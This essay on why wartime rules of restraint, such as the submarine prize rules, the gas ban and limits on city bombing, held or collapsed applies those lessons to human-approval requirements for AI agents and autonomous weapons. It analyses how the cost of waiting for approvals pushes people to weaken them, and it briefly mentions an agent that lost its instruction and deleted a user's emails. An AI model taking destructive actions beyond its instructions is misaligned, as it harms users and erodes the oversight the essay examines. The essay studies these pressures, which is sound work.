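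The United States abandoned the submarine rules within a few hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare", according to HistoryNet's review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, *Execute Against Japan* (2009). The crews had not trained for this. Dick Voge, a submarine commander, wrote that they had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war". Holwitt reports that the first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorization because the order contradicted the navy's own instructions. When the navy reissued those instructions in April 1944, they still required American submarines to obey Article 22.

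The planning behind the order predated Pearl Harbor, so revenge does not fully explain it. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with demolishing the idea that the navy turned to unrestricted warfare only because of the attack. Fenrick cites a similar finding by the historian J. E. Talbott, who thought the order mattered less than the earlier decisions to build a long-range submarine and to plan for economic warfare. By the time anyone had to decide whether to obey the rule, the navy already had a submarine and a strategy that made little sense under it.

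The American submarine campaign succeeded where the German one of 1917 had failed. US submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totaling about 4.8 million tons. Japan had started the war with 6.3 million tons. After the surrender, Japan's cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. The blockade also starved soldiers and civilians. In February 1946, an American defender of the order said that obeying the treaty would have prolonged the war and increased casualties (Evening Star, *Unrestricted Warfare*, 1946).

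The navy discarded the old rule without replacing it. When the submarine commander Slade Cutter asked whether he had to keep sinking small fishing boats, his admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide, and Cutter stopped. Another commander, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on the survivors of a troop transport. He reasoned that every soldier who reached shore might kill an American, but most of the survivors were Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt calls this a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare with no new limit in place.

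### How guns and radios made obedience dangerous

Article 22 protected merchant ships from submarines but didn't forbid them to carry guns or radios, and Britain used both. An Admiralty handbook of 1938 told merchant captains what to do in a war, and the Germans had obtained it. From the start of the war, British ships had orders to report the position of every submarine they sighted. On 24 September 1939 Britain announced that it would soon arm all its merchant ships, and on 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if they could.

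When a U-boat surfaced to question a British freighter, the freighter might therefore shell it, ram it or bring in aircraft within minutes. Kranzbühler gave the example of a fast merchant ship of 20,000 tons. If a slow trawler with two guns escorted the ship, everyone agreed that a submarine could sink it without warning. If the owners instead mounted those two guns, or even six, on the ship itself, the prosecution's reading would have required the submarine to surface, order the ship to stop and wait for it to fire first. The United States had come close to admitting this problem in 1916, when it acknowledged that arming merchant ships put submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable".

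Merchant captains were in no better position. They would probably lose their ships if they stopped when ordered, but if they fled, they might count as persistently refusing to stop, and a submarine could then lawfully torpedo their ships. A critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1932 complained that flight had previously justified only capture. Merchant captains therefore had good reason to call for help or shoot, which gave submarine captains good reason not to surface. Each side could claim that its measures were a defense against the other's.

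It is hard to tell which side broke the rules first. The 1938 handbook let merchant ships fire first, but only if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and later instructions stated that it had. The American officers at Nuremberg compared the two navies to boxers, each expecting the other to strike the first foul blow and ready to retaliate at once. They found the evidence on timing far from clear.

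Aircraft also made rescue dangerous. In September 1942 a U-boat sank the troopship *Laconia*, and its crew discovered that the ship was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The U-boat's captain, Werner Hartenstein, called for help over open radio and promised not to attack any ship that came, provided nobody attacked him. Dönitz sent more U-boats, which towed lifeboats toward Africa. On the fourth day an American bomber found Hartenstein's boat towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross on a white flag. The bomber's crew asked their base for instructions, and the base told them to attack. The next day Dönitz forbade his captains to rescue anyone except people with useful information. Mallison and Mallison consider the bombing a war crime on its face and blame it for Dönitz's order. But his captains already had orders not to pick people up, so the bombing can't explain the whole policy.

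### The judgment on Dönitz

The charges against Dönitz at Nuremberg included waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol. The tribunal divided this charge by type of ship and type of duty. It did not hold him guilty for submarine warfare against British armed merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, often sailed them in convoy and made them part of its naval warning network, according to the judgment on PHDN. But Germany had also declared zones in which U-boats could sink neutral ships on sight. The tribunal held that sinking neutral ships there without warning violated the protocol, because the governments that wrote it knew about such zones from the previous war and had made no exception for them.

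The judges also found that he had breached the rules on rescue. His lawyers argued that a submarine's safety comes first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true but thought it made no difference. They wrote that a commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". They did not find it proved that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors.

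The tribunal then declined to punish Dönitz for any of these breaches, and his ten-year sentence rested on other grounds. The tribunal's two main reasons were that Britain had announced in May 1940 that it would sink every vessel at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and that the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated in writing that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Kranzbühler had asked for Nimitz's evidence, and the American judge Francis Biddle insisted on obtaining it, according to Harbin in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*. Nimitz also said that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarines in undue extra danger or kept them from completing their mission.

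Fenrick calls this the only known case in which a war crimes defendant successfully pleaded that the other side had done the same. Mallison and Mallison go further and argue that the judges should not have convicted Dönitz over neutral ships at all, since most neutral ships in the Atlantic were by then serving the Allied war effort. Whether or not they are right, the court confirmed that the rule was valid law and that a leading offender had broken it, but attached no penalty. Outside enforcement failed here partly because the countries judging Dönitz had done much the same thing.

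### Which cause mattered most

There are four competing explanations: the submarine was unfit for the task, enemy countermeasures made obeying the rules too dangerous, each side was retaliating against the other, and Germany had little to gain from a rule that protected merchant ships. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offers a fifth, based on military culture. Each of the first four is partly true, but some cases are more useful than others for telling them apart.

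The submarine's design clearly mattered. Germany also sent disguised surface raiders against merchant ships in the same war and under the same treaty, and Stephen Roskill, the official British historian of the naval war, judged that with one conspicuous exception their captains showed due regard for international law. If contempt for the law or a wish for revenge had been enough to explain the U-boats' conduct, the raiders should have behaved much worse. The comparison is limited, however, because there were few raiders and they worked under different conditions.

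But the submarine's design alone cannot explain the timing. U-boats followed the prize rules for months in 1916 and for some weeks in 1939, so they were able to obey them. Countermeasures help explain why this became harder, since stopping an unarmed freighter that kept radio silence was far safer than stopping an armed one that could radio for help. They explain Germany's conduct better than America's. Stark sent his order within hours of Pearl Harbor, before American submarines had met any Japanese defenses. Holwitt describes Japan as careless about protecting its merchant ships, and Japan did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944. The US Navy may have expected stronger defenses, but it was not reacting to losses.

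Retaliation seems to have been more an excuse than a cause. If Germany had believed it was openly exercising a right of reprisal, it would have had no need to forge logs and blame mines for sinkings. The American officers thought Germany had wanted to escape the treaty anyway and had an obvious interest in looking like the injured party. Theodore Roscoe, who wrote a semi-official history of the American submarines, said that "military imperative" had mattered more than reprisal on the American side too. Kranzbühler himself observed that new methods of war often start as reprisals and later continue without that justification.

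A more persuasive explanation is that Germany had little to gain from the rule. Britain depended on merchant shipping and had a surface fleet strong enough to stop enemy trade without submarines. The rule took away Germany's best weapon against British shipping and offered it little protection in return. Fenrick calls the protocol, if read literally, virtually unworkable in a general war where one side dominates the surface, because the two sides don't benefit about equally. Watts reports that Hays Parks, a military lawyer, saw the rule as a disingenuous attempt to shift the naval balance after Britain had failed to get submarines banned.

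This may explain why Germany abandoned the rule early in both wars, but not why the United States and Britain also abandoned it. The United States had treated the freedom of merchant ships as a founding principle and had gone to war in 1917 partly to defend it. Britain, the rule's chief sponsor, adopted a policy of sinking ships on sight in the waters off Norway and Denmark. Their long commitment to the rule did little to restrain either country once it had a use for submarines against enemy shipping.

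In all these cases, obeying the rules would have taken away most of the submarine's value. Exemptions from attack lasted longest where attacking a ship would have hurt the attacker in other ways. The German order of 18 January 1940 spared the ships of four powerful neutral countries, and American submarines later left Soviet ships alone in the Pacific. O'Connell, a legal historian whom Fenrick quotes, concluded that law influences naval conduct most in small, local wars and least when a war becomes global and the participants grow desperate.

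Lin is largely right about the submarine, although the German navy kept a rule it hated for much of 1916 to avoid war with the United States. Clearer rules could have settled whether an armed freighter was still a merchant ship, but surfacing beside one would have been just as dangerous.

### A test of operational incompatibility

A rule and a tool are operationally incompatible when obeying the rule takes away the tool's advantage or endangers the person who obeys. The submarine's history suggests three questions for finding such cases:

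1. Does obeying forfeit the advantage for which people use the tool?
2. Does obeying endanger the one who obeys?
3. Is it true that no redesign, of the tool or of the rule, could still serve the rule's purpose?

The rule and the tool conflict if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, and the conflict will probably last if the answer to the third is yes. For submarines in a major war, the answer to all three was yes.

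A submarine's advantage was that it could attack unseen, and the rule required it to surface first. Most rules that add a delay do much less damage, because a tool that is a tenth slower keeps the advantage people use it for. The pressure to drop a rule therefore depends on how much advantage it removes, and that varies with the occasion. A U-boat lost fairly little by stopping an unarmed ship near land, far from enemy aircraft. For AI agents too, the loss from requiring human confirmation will differ from task to task.

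The submarine rules failed partly because obeying them was dangerous. In the German navy, some of the resistance came from superiors rather than captains. Dönitz and his witness said that he had forbidden rescue because young captains kept wanting to help shipwrecked sailors and risked their boats by doing so. His explanation was self-serving, but it is plausible that commanders who have to count lost boats will object to a dangerous rule sooner than the people on the spot. The enemy can also make a rule more dangerous to follow. Once merchant ships carried guns and radios, a tolerable duty became a reckless one, even though the treaty had not changed.

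A company whose agent waits for approval will rarely be in physical danger. It may lose customers or money, which is serious, but it can often survive the loss and try again.

Attempts to redesign the rule did not give Germany a workable alternative. Britain moved part of the search from the sea to the harbor by denying port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to ships without a British warrant. This worked because Britain controlled the ports, so it was no use to Germany. Hartenstein improvised another redesign over the radio when he promised safety to rescuers. It might have saved many more lives, but it depended on the enemy's cooperation and lasted only until the bomber arrived.

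The modern US Navy has partly changed the duty. Under its handbook for commanders, submarines should search for survivors after an attack. If searching would put the submarine in undue danger or interfere with its mission, the crew should instead report the survivors' location to someone who can help. Harbin points out that this exception is wide, and the exception's wording is very close to Nimitz's description of what American submarines did in the Pacific. Reporting serves part of the duty's purpose because it may save people in the water, but it doesn't get them off the ship before the torpedo hits.

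Holwitt notes that nuclear submarines, though larger than their predecessors, can still seldom spare a prize crew, and he doubts that any commander would give up stealth to inspect a cargo. Yet the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, still lists the place-of-safety rule, and the Lieber Institute notes that states have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the 1930s. Harbin thinks that keeping unrealistic rules may do more harm than good by weakening respect for law in general.

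AI agents differ most from submarines on the third question. A developer can change when an agent asks for approval, what it does while it waits, and which actions it can take without asking. These changes are far easier than finding room for a freighter's crew inside a submarine, but the redesigned rule may no longer serve its purpose. A log of an agent's actions, like the radio report of survivors, would serve only part of it.

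The test comes from the case it explains, which is an obvious weakness. It would be of little use if rules that fail it have often survived, or if rules that pass it have collapsed just as fast. It also leaves out the consequences of breaking a rule, which restrained the U-boats for most of 1916. A rule can fail all three parts and still last for a while if someone powerful enough to punish violations is watching.

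The Nuremberg judges held that a submarine that couldn't obey the rules had to let the ship pass. In a major war, their reading turned a rule about how to attack merchant ships into a ban on most such attacks. Similarly, requiring human approval for each shot from a missile defense system with only seconds to react would mean giving up the system's fastest mode. Supporters of that requirement may be right, but they would have to persuade governments to give up this mode while their rivals keep it.

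## Why other rules of conduct in war held

Between the world wars, governments tried to limit three kinds of attack that they considered barbaric: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using poison gas. In the Second World War, the submarine rules began to break down within weeks. For most of the first year, Britain and Germany tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians. The ban on gas held nearly everywhere until the war ended. The governments, the war and the stakes were the same in all three cases, so something else must explain why the gas ban lasted longer than the other rules.

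### Strong norms and military culture

Jeffrey Legro, the political scientist who explains the submarine's history by military culture, compared the three prohibitions in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He asked whether the strongest norm had lasted longest. It would be circular to call a norm strong because states obeyed it, so he scored each one on three qualities that don't depend on wartime behavior:

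- Specificity is how precisely the norm defines what it allows and forbids.
- Durability is how long it has existed and how well it has survived violations.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy.

The submarine norm scored highest for strength. Its text was detailed, it came from much older rules for surface ships, and dozens of governments had accepted it. Gas came in the middle. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but armies had evaded and then ignored an earlier ban in the First World War, and neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the new one. Bombing came last, because governments never concluded a treaty on it. The submarine rules nevertheless broke first and the gas ban held, so the strength of the norm did not decide which rules lasted.

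Legro then tested a second explanation, military culture. He expected each armed service to push for the weapons that suited its beliefs about the right way to fight and to neglect the others, regardless of treaties. He checked both explanations against eight cases, each covering one country's conduct with one of the three weapons. Military culture fitted seven of the cases, while norm strength fitted three and a half.

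Two submarine captains in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) show the difference. The German U-boat arm taught its men to be aggressive and not to miss opportunities, and had to explain the rules of restraint to them on the eve of war. On the clear evening of the day Britain declared war, a U-boat captain torpedoed the liner *Athenia*. The Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as scouts that might occasionally hit a warship. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so *Salmon*'s captain could lawfully have torpedoed it while submerged.

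The American submarine fleet was the case that didn't fit Legro's theory that military culture explains restraint. The US Navy, like the Royal Navy, had largely ignored the submarine between the wars, despite its potential value against Japan. It had also planned to obey the London rules, so the theory predicted restraint, but the navy abandoned the rules on its first day of war. This is a little less surprising given Holwitt's evidence that planning for the order to abandon them began before Pearl Harbor, and a defender of Legro could say that the navy's culture had already started to change at the top. But that change would also need a cause, and the obvious candidate is how much damage a submarine could do to Japanese shipping once it no longer had to surface first.

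This favors the explanation from operational incompatibility, and on a closer look Britain's conduct does too. The British surface fleet cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war, so British submarines had little to gain by breaking the rule. Britain dropped the rule in the spring of 1940, when German ships were supplying the campaign in Norway. A service's beliefs may guide its conduct while a rule is easy to keep, but matter much less once the rule gets in the way of winning.

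One miss in eight is weak evidence, however, and the two explanations overlap. The German army disliked gas because it hindered the fast advances that German officers believed in. Their dislike therefore reflected both their culture and the effects of gas on a battlefield.

### The conditions for restraint

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023, start from the weapon instead of the service that uses it. They ask whether states want a limit and whether they can keep one. States want a limit when a weapon's military value is low compared with its horror. A weapon can be horrible because it causes needless suffering, because it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or because it threatens to upset the political order. Four things then make the limit easier to keep:

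1. Everyone can see where the line is.
2. States are able to comply, and won't cross the line by accident.
3. Each state can verify what the others are doing.
4. Only a few countries need to agree.

Whether states abide by limits on a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them won't give them up because nothing else can replace them. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs even though they had signed no agreement on them.

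The table below applies these conditions to four rules. Lamberth and Scharre discuss the three weapons but don't grade them, and they don't analyze the treatment of prisoners.

| Condition | Gas, 1939–45 | Blinding lasers | City bombing, 1940 | Prisoners of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of breaking the rule | Modest | Low | High, in British eyes | Low |
| Perceived horror | High | High | High | High |
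| Clarity | High | High | Low | High |
| Ability to comply | High | High | Low | Mixed |
| Verification | Fairly good | Little tested | Good | Good in camps, poor at capture |
| Parties needed | Few | Many, though few could build one | Two | Usually two sides |
| Result | Mostly held | Has held | Collapsed | Depended on the enemy |

Gas is an especially useful case because one attempt to ban it failed and a later one mostly worked. The 1899 declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that it had fired no projectile. Both sides then used gas freely, hoping to break the stalemate. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, estimate that gas killed 90,000 people, less than 1 percent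 of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

By 1939, then, generals knew roughly what they would give up by not using gas. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use gas against captured ports, but it expected ordinary explosives to work better against troops landing on the beaches.

The new ban also left no loophole like the one at Ypres. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that its simplicity mattered a great deal. Enemies in the middle of a war are in no position to negotiate how much gas to allow, where and against whom, as a rule of "some gas" would have required. They could follow "no gas" without settling those questions. Leaders could also easily enforce the ban on their own side by keeping gas in central depots, where no lieutenant could use it on impulse.

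The ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, is a good model for drafting because it avoids technical limits that might soon become obsolete. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and leaves armies free to use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. But the ban is weak evidence that rules hold under competitive pressure, because an army that obeys it loses very little, and governments agreed to it before any army had come to depend on such a weapon.

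### How a stray raid ended restraint over cities

In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the law protected only undefended cities and Warsaw had defenses. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. Hitler's orders limited attacks there to military targets and allowed only him to decide whether to bomb civilians in reprisal.

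Both sides could still bomb factories, railways and refineries, which stood in or near cities. Bombers were so inaccurate that crews couldn't reliably obey an order to hit only the factory. On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft lost their way and bombed central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and neither side held back after that. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule is hard to keep if people can break it by mistake.

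Legro's evidence suggests that the mistake mattered less than the reaction to it. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers raided Mönchengladbach in Germany, possibly without authority, and Germany did not respond. Hitler reportedly blamed the early British raids on someone losing his head. The raid on London involved twelve aircraft and killed four people, and the British had good reason to suspect an accident. Yet Churchill, who had been asking about an attack on Berlin since July, called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for the city.

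Legro traces the difference to the two air forces. The German air force existed mainly to support the army, while the British one had spent twenty years preparing to bomb the enemy's homeland. Hugh Trenchard, its longtime chief, taught that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one, a figure for which he apparently had no evidence. He promoted officers who agreed with him, and the service's new colleges taught his doctrine to the rest. When Churchill wanted to strike at Germany in 1940, bombing was the option the air force had ready. He had doubted for years that terrorizing civilians could win a war, but in July he wrote that he saw no other way through.

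Incompatibility explains this about as well as culture does. After the fall of France, Britain had hardly any means of attacking Germany except bombing, and a rule that its bombers couldn't obey would have required it to give up bombing.

Accidents with gas went very differently:

- In 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that Poland's leaders hadn't ordered it, and a German general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
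- In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the enemy might have dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise ignored the matter.
- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbor of Bari. The raid and the gas killed about a thousand civilians, as well as soldiers. The Allies censored the medical reports and, when the secret began to leak, prepared a statement that their policy had not changed.

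Neither side's generals wanted a gas war, so they gave the enemy the benefit of the doubt even when the evidence pointed to a violation. A rule can survive many violations if the people who would have to respond are reluctant to do so, but it can fall after just one if they have been waiting for an excuse to abandon it.

### Prisoners

An army gains little by killing people who have surrendered. It loses the information they might have given and teaches the enemy to fight to the death. The rule against it is also simple, but it can be hard to follow because guarding a prisoner takes time and men, and the decision often falls to a frightened soldier with no officer nearby. Nobody inspects captures as they happen, though the Red Cross can visit prison camps.

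Whether the rules held depended heavily on who was fighting whom. In the Second World War, Germany mostly kept British and American prisoners alive, while about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. This was mainly because of Nazi ideology, though Germany used the excuse that the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners. Mistreating prisoners could even enforce a rule about weapons. During the First World War, British and French troops were said to torture and kill Germans they caught with a saw-backed bayonet, and Germany withdrew the bayonet.

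Of the four rules, this one looks most like a confirmation requirement. It governs a great many separate decisions that junior people make in a hurry and mostly out of sight, and obeying it slows them down. Using gas is closer to a single decision that a government controls.

### Gas where nobody could retaliate

Lamberth and Scharre think states keep such limits mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Several governments made this explicit when they joined the Geneva Protocol by reserving the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, object that armies often refrained from using gas even when they faced no threat of retaliation. They cite the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Their most striking example is the Pacific in the Second World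 War, where American troops used flamethrowers against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective and Japan could not have retaliated.

They also ask why fear of retaliation would have prevented the use of gas when it didn't prevent firebombing or submarine warfare, which were also horrible. They answer that decades of treaties and public disgust had set gas apart as a weapon that decent states weren't supposed to use. Because gas was disreputable, armies didn't make it part of their normal equipment and training, and because they were unprepared to use it, they had less reason to want it. On this account, the low military value of gas was partly a result of the taboo, so it can't fully explain why the taboo lasted.

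The objection seems right that fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, but it is less convincing as a case for the power of stigma. American troops used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, so that example works only if tear gas doesn't count. The Pacific example is weaker than it looks, because General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese in 1945. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses his proposal to argue that a taboo can stop restraining people when it conflicts with another norm. Those who did use gas often used it against people who couldn't respond in kind, as Japan did against China, Egypt in Yemen, and Bashar al-Assad against Syrians. Stigma seems to have restrained many, but not all, of the governments that had no retaliation to fear.

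According to this argument, a prohibition can keep a tool marginal if it takes hold before an organization has built its plans around the tool. A later prohibition has to overcome training, budgets and careers that already depend on the tool.

### Scoring a confirmation rule

A confirmation rule doesn't ban a weapon. Someone who breaks it gains speed and can leave the agent unattended. Lamberth and Scharre wrote about military AI in general, before agents like Claude Code existed, but their conditions apply fairly well to confirmation rules.

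The rule scores badly on value against horror for most commercial work, because unattended work is a large part of what makes an agent worth having and nobody is horrified by an unapproved shell command. Most people found even the deletion of Summer Yue's emails funny or alarming rather than horrifying. The rule scores better when the stakes are higher, since many people are repelled by the idea of a machine deciding to kill someone, though in missile defense speed also becomes more valuable. Lamberth and Scharre add that people who believe AI has superhuman precision could see less danger in it, whether or not they are right.

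A rule's clarity depends on how much it covers. "A person must approve every action" is as simple as "no gas", but almost nobody wants to work that way. The rules in use have thresholds, approvals that last for a session and lists of harmless commands. They resemble the rules on bombing, which allowed some targets and not others, and people can stretch each exception. A narrower rule can be both simple and tolerable. "No agent may delete a live database without a person's approval" leaves little to argue about except what counts as approval, though that question did give the British government room for maneuver on autonomous weapons.

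The confirmation rule scores highest on ability to comply. A bomber crew in 1940 couldn't make its bombs land on the factory, but a developer can make software wait for confirmation. Accidents still happen, as they did when Yue's agent lost her instruction. The experience with gas suggests keeping dangerous capabilities under central control. An agent without the password for payments or deletions can't pay or delete anything by mistake, even if it loses an instruction. Terminal 3's payroll credential works this way. The rule scores much lower for a weapon that has lost contact with its operators, since the weapon can comply only by doing nothing.

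Human confirmation requirements score worst on verification. A soldier's mustard gas burns are evidence that someone used gas, even if his own side prefers to ignore it, but an airstrike leaves the same crater whether or not a person approved it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an autonomous weapon may look just like an ordinary one, and that a state could update the software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest continuous monitoring, or building the permitted behavior into hardware that is hard to change. Either might show that a weapon or an agent had waited for a person's signal, but not that the person had thought about the decision.

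The number of parties that would have to agree is harder to assess. Any company or army can use agents, so a general rule would need the consent of many competing organizations. But a handful of developers decide what the most popular agents do by default, so an agreement among them would reach most users. It would not bind people who run models that anyone can download and modify. Lamberth and Scharre found that open versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months of the originals, which gives some idea of how long such an agreement could work before open models offered a way around it.

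Their history suggests two other factors, one that works against confirmation requirements and one that favors them. Limits are easier to impose on a tool before anyone relies on it, and people already rely on coding agents. But limits also tend to succeed when they build on older ones, as the ban on gas built on an ancient revulsion against poison. Confirmation rules build on accepted practices such as requiring a second signature on a large payment. Most finance departments would consider it normal to require a person's approval before an agent moves a million dollars.

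A broad rule that covers all of an agent's actions roughly resembles the bombing rules, but compliance is harder to verify. A narrow rule for a few grave actions is closer to the ban on blinding lasers, because it takes away little that anyone needs. These scores apply when no government or court has authority over the competitors.

### Culture in an organization built around agents

Legro borrowed the idea of organizational culture from business research. Analysts had wondered why Japanese firms did so much better than Western firms with similar formal structures, and many concluded that the reason was shared assumptions about how to work. Such assumptions need not be written down. IBM had no written policy on clothing, but for many years an employee who didn't wear a white shirt and dark suit risked his career.

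A software company's culture, in this sense, is what its people take to be the normal way to get work done. A confirmation policy may say very little about it. The methods Legro used on armies would look at plans, training and promotions instead. For a company that uses agents, some revealing questions would be:

- Do schedules assume that agents will work overnight, when nobody is awake to approve anything?
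- How many agents does one engineer supervise?
- What happens to an engineer who refuses a request and delays a release?
- Do new employees learn to do the work themselves, or only to direct agents that do it?

A company's own choices can make its confirmation policy impossible to follow. Suppose it gives each engineer twenty agents and sets deadlines to match. Approving each action would then take more than a small delay, because the company would have to hire many more people or cut its output. This conflict would come from the company's culture and would not have arisen from the technology alone. The Royal Air Force's culture had put Britain in a similar position by 1940.

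Past investment makes this hard to reverse. An organization gets better at the methods it uses, so they keep looking better than alternatives that have received little money or attention. Engineers who rarely read code closely will probably get worse at it and miss more problems when they approve changes. Managers can then truthfully say that human review isn't worth the wait.

Culture would also affect how a company interprets accidents and its rivals' actions. A company that already wants to drop its prompts may treat a report that a rival has done so as a sufficient excuse, much as Britain treated the stray raid on London. If its own agent destroys something, it is likely to blame an unusual configuration. A company that distrusts agents would treat the same accident as proof that it was right to keep its prompts. These predictions come from Legro's theory, which he tested on armed forces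 in a single war, and companies may behave differently.

Armies could resist or accept a confirmation requirement, depending on who gives the approval. Many officers prize initiative and resent asking headquarters for permission. The German army found gas awkward partly because using it in an attack required central control, while its system left decisions to commanders on the spot. Officers would likewise resist a rule that sent every strike to a distant approver, but letting the officer in the field give the approval would fit that tradition rather well.

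Professional pride might protect a human confirmation requirement. British officers after the First World War disliked gas because it brought civilian chemists into their business, gave special privileges to technical units and complicated the kind of battle they understood. Autonomous weapons shift decisions from officers to programmers, and some officers may object for equally self-interested reasons. Bode and Huelss expect military standards of efficiency to push humans out of these decisions, but officers may believe that doing their job properly includes making the decisions themselves.

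But officers who have commanded drone swarms since the academy may see little dignity in approving each shot. Legro recommends that civilian experts with high-level authority review military plans before a war, because the service's habits have already narrowed leaders' options by the time they have to choose. For a confirmation rule, the reviewers would have to check whether the plans leave anyone enough time to reject a shot.

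## How much waiting for a person costs

Whether anyone has time to reject a shot, or a shell command, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes n actions of a seconds each. It stops for approval k times, and each time a person takes h seconds to respond. If the agent does nothing else while it waits, then

total time = n·a + k·h

where n·a is the agent's own work and k·h is the waiting.

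### A worked example

A coding agent that takes 200 actions of 3 seconds each and needs 40 approvals of 30 seconds each would need 30 minutes to finish a task, 10 for the work and 20 for the waiting. A rival's agent that did the same work without asking for approval would finish in 10 minutes.

Now suppose a new model makes both agents ten times faster. The rival finishes in 1 minute, but the agent that asks for confirmation still needs 21 because its user reads no faster.

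| Minutes per task | Original agent | Agent ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 10 | 1 |
| 5 plan approvals of 30 seconds | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 approvals of 30 seconds | 30 | 21 |

Programmers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. The 40 approvals made the original agent take three times as long as its rival, and they make the faster agent take 21 times as long.

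The approvals add 20 minutes in both cases, though, and some users care mainly about that delay. Someone who needs a single report by Friday waits 20 minutes whichever model does the work. A company that sells as many finished tasks as it can cares more about the ratio, so faster agents increase the pressure mainly for high-volume work.

Real improvements are usually smaller than tenfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced the model in September 2026, gives a time of about 40 minutes for a simulated computer task, compared with 75 for an earlier model. If waiting for a person's approvals added 20 minutes to each, the wait would rise from 21% of the total time to 33%. Customers also pay for speed. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times faster for twice the price, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls a remarkably good deal. At best, that would cut the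 original agent's work from 10 minutes to 4. A user who gave no approvals would get the result 60% sooner, but a user who gave 40 would get it only 20% sooner and might start to question the approvals.

Plan approval appears to take very little time in the table, but 30 seconds is not long to read a plan. If each plan takes four minutes to read properly, five plans take as much time as the 40 small approvals did. Plan approval may still be worthwhile, since a person who reads five plans carefully probably learns more than one who glances at 40 commands.

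The least predictable number is h, because it includes the time before the person notices the request. If 39 approvals take 30 seconds each and one arrives just as the user leaves for an hour's lunch, the task takes about an hour and a half. Waits can be even longer overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about three corporate customers, describes an agent that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. If it had stopped for approval at 10:05, after he had gone to bed, that one request would have held up the work all night.

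People in a hurry can shorten the wait in ways that correspond closely to the four forms of erosion. Turning approval off sets k to zero, which is repeal. Exempting common commands lowers k. Approving without reading lowers h; 40 approvals at two seconds each take only 80 seconds. An automated reviewer replaces the person's response time with a machine's. A manager who measures only speed cannot distinguish these changes from harmless improvements, such as a clearer explanation that lets the user decide sooner.

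### One person and several agents

The original agent needs its user's attention for 20 minutes out of every 30, so one person can keep at most one and a half such agents busy. At 20 minutes of approvals per task, the person can finish at most three tasks an hour, however many agents there are and however fast they run.

If each task needs five 30-second plan approvals, it takes two and a half minutes of the person's time, so the limit rises to 24 tasks an hour. Five agents working at the original speed would reach that limit. Delays start with fewer than five agents, because several may request approval at once.

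An engineer running twenty agents without approvals could finish 120 tasks an hour, forty times as many as with 40 approvals per task. Waiting is a nuisance with one agent, but at this scale the competitive pressure becomes severe, because a company that needs two approvers for every three agents gives up most of the savings it bought them for.

Zhou usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. Vorwerck says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel, which is consistent with the arithmetic. She also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. If approvals fell by the same factor, the 40 in the example would become four or five, which would involve about as much waiting as plan approval.

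### From a cost to a weaker rule

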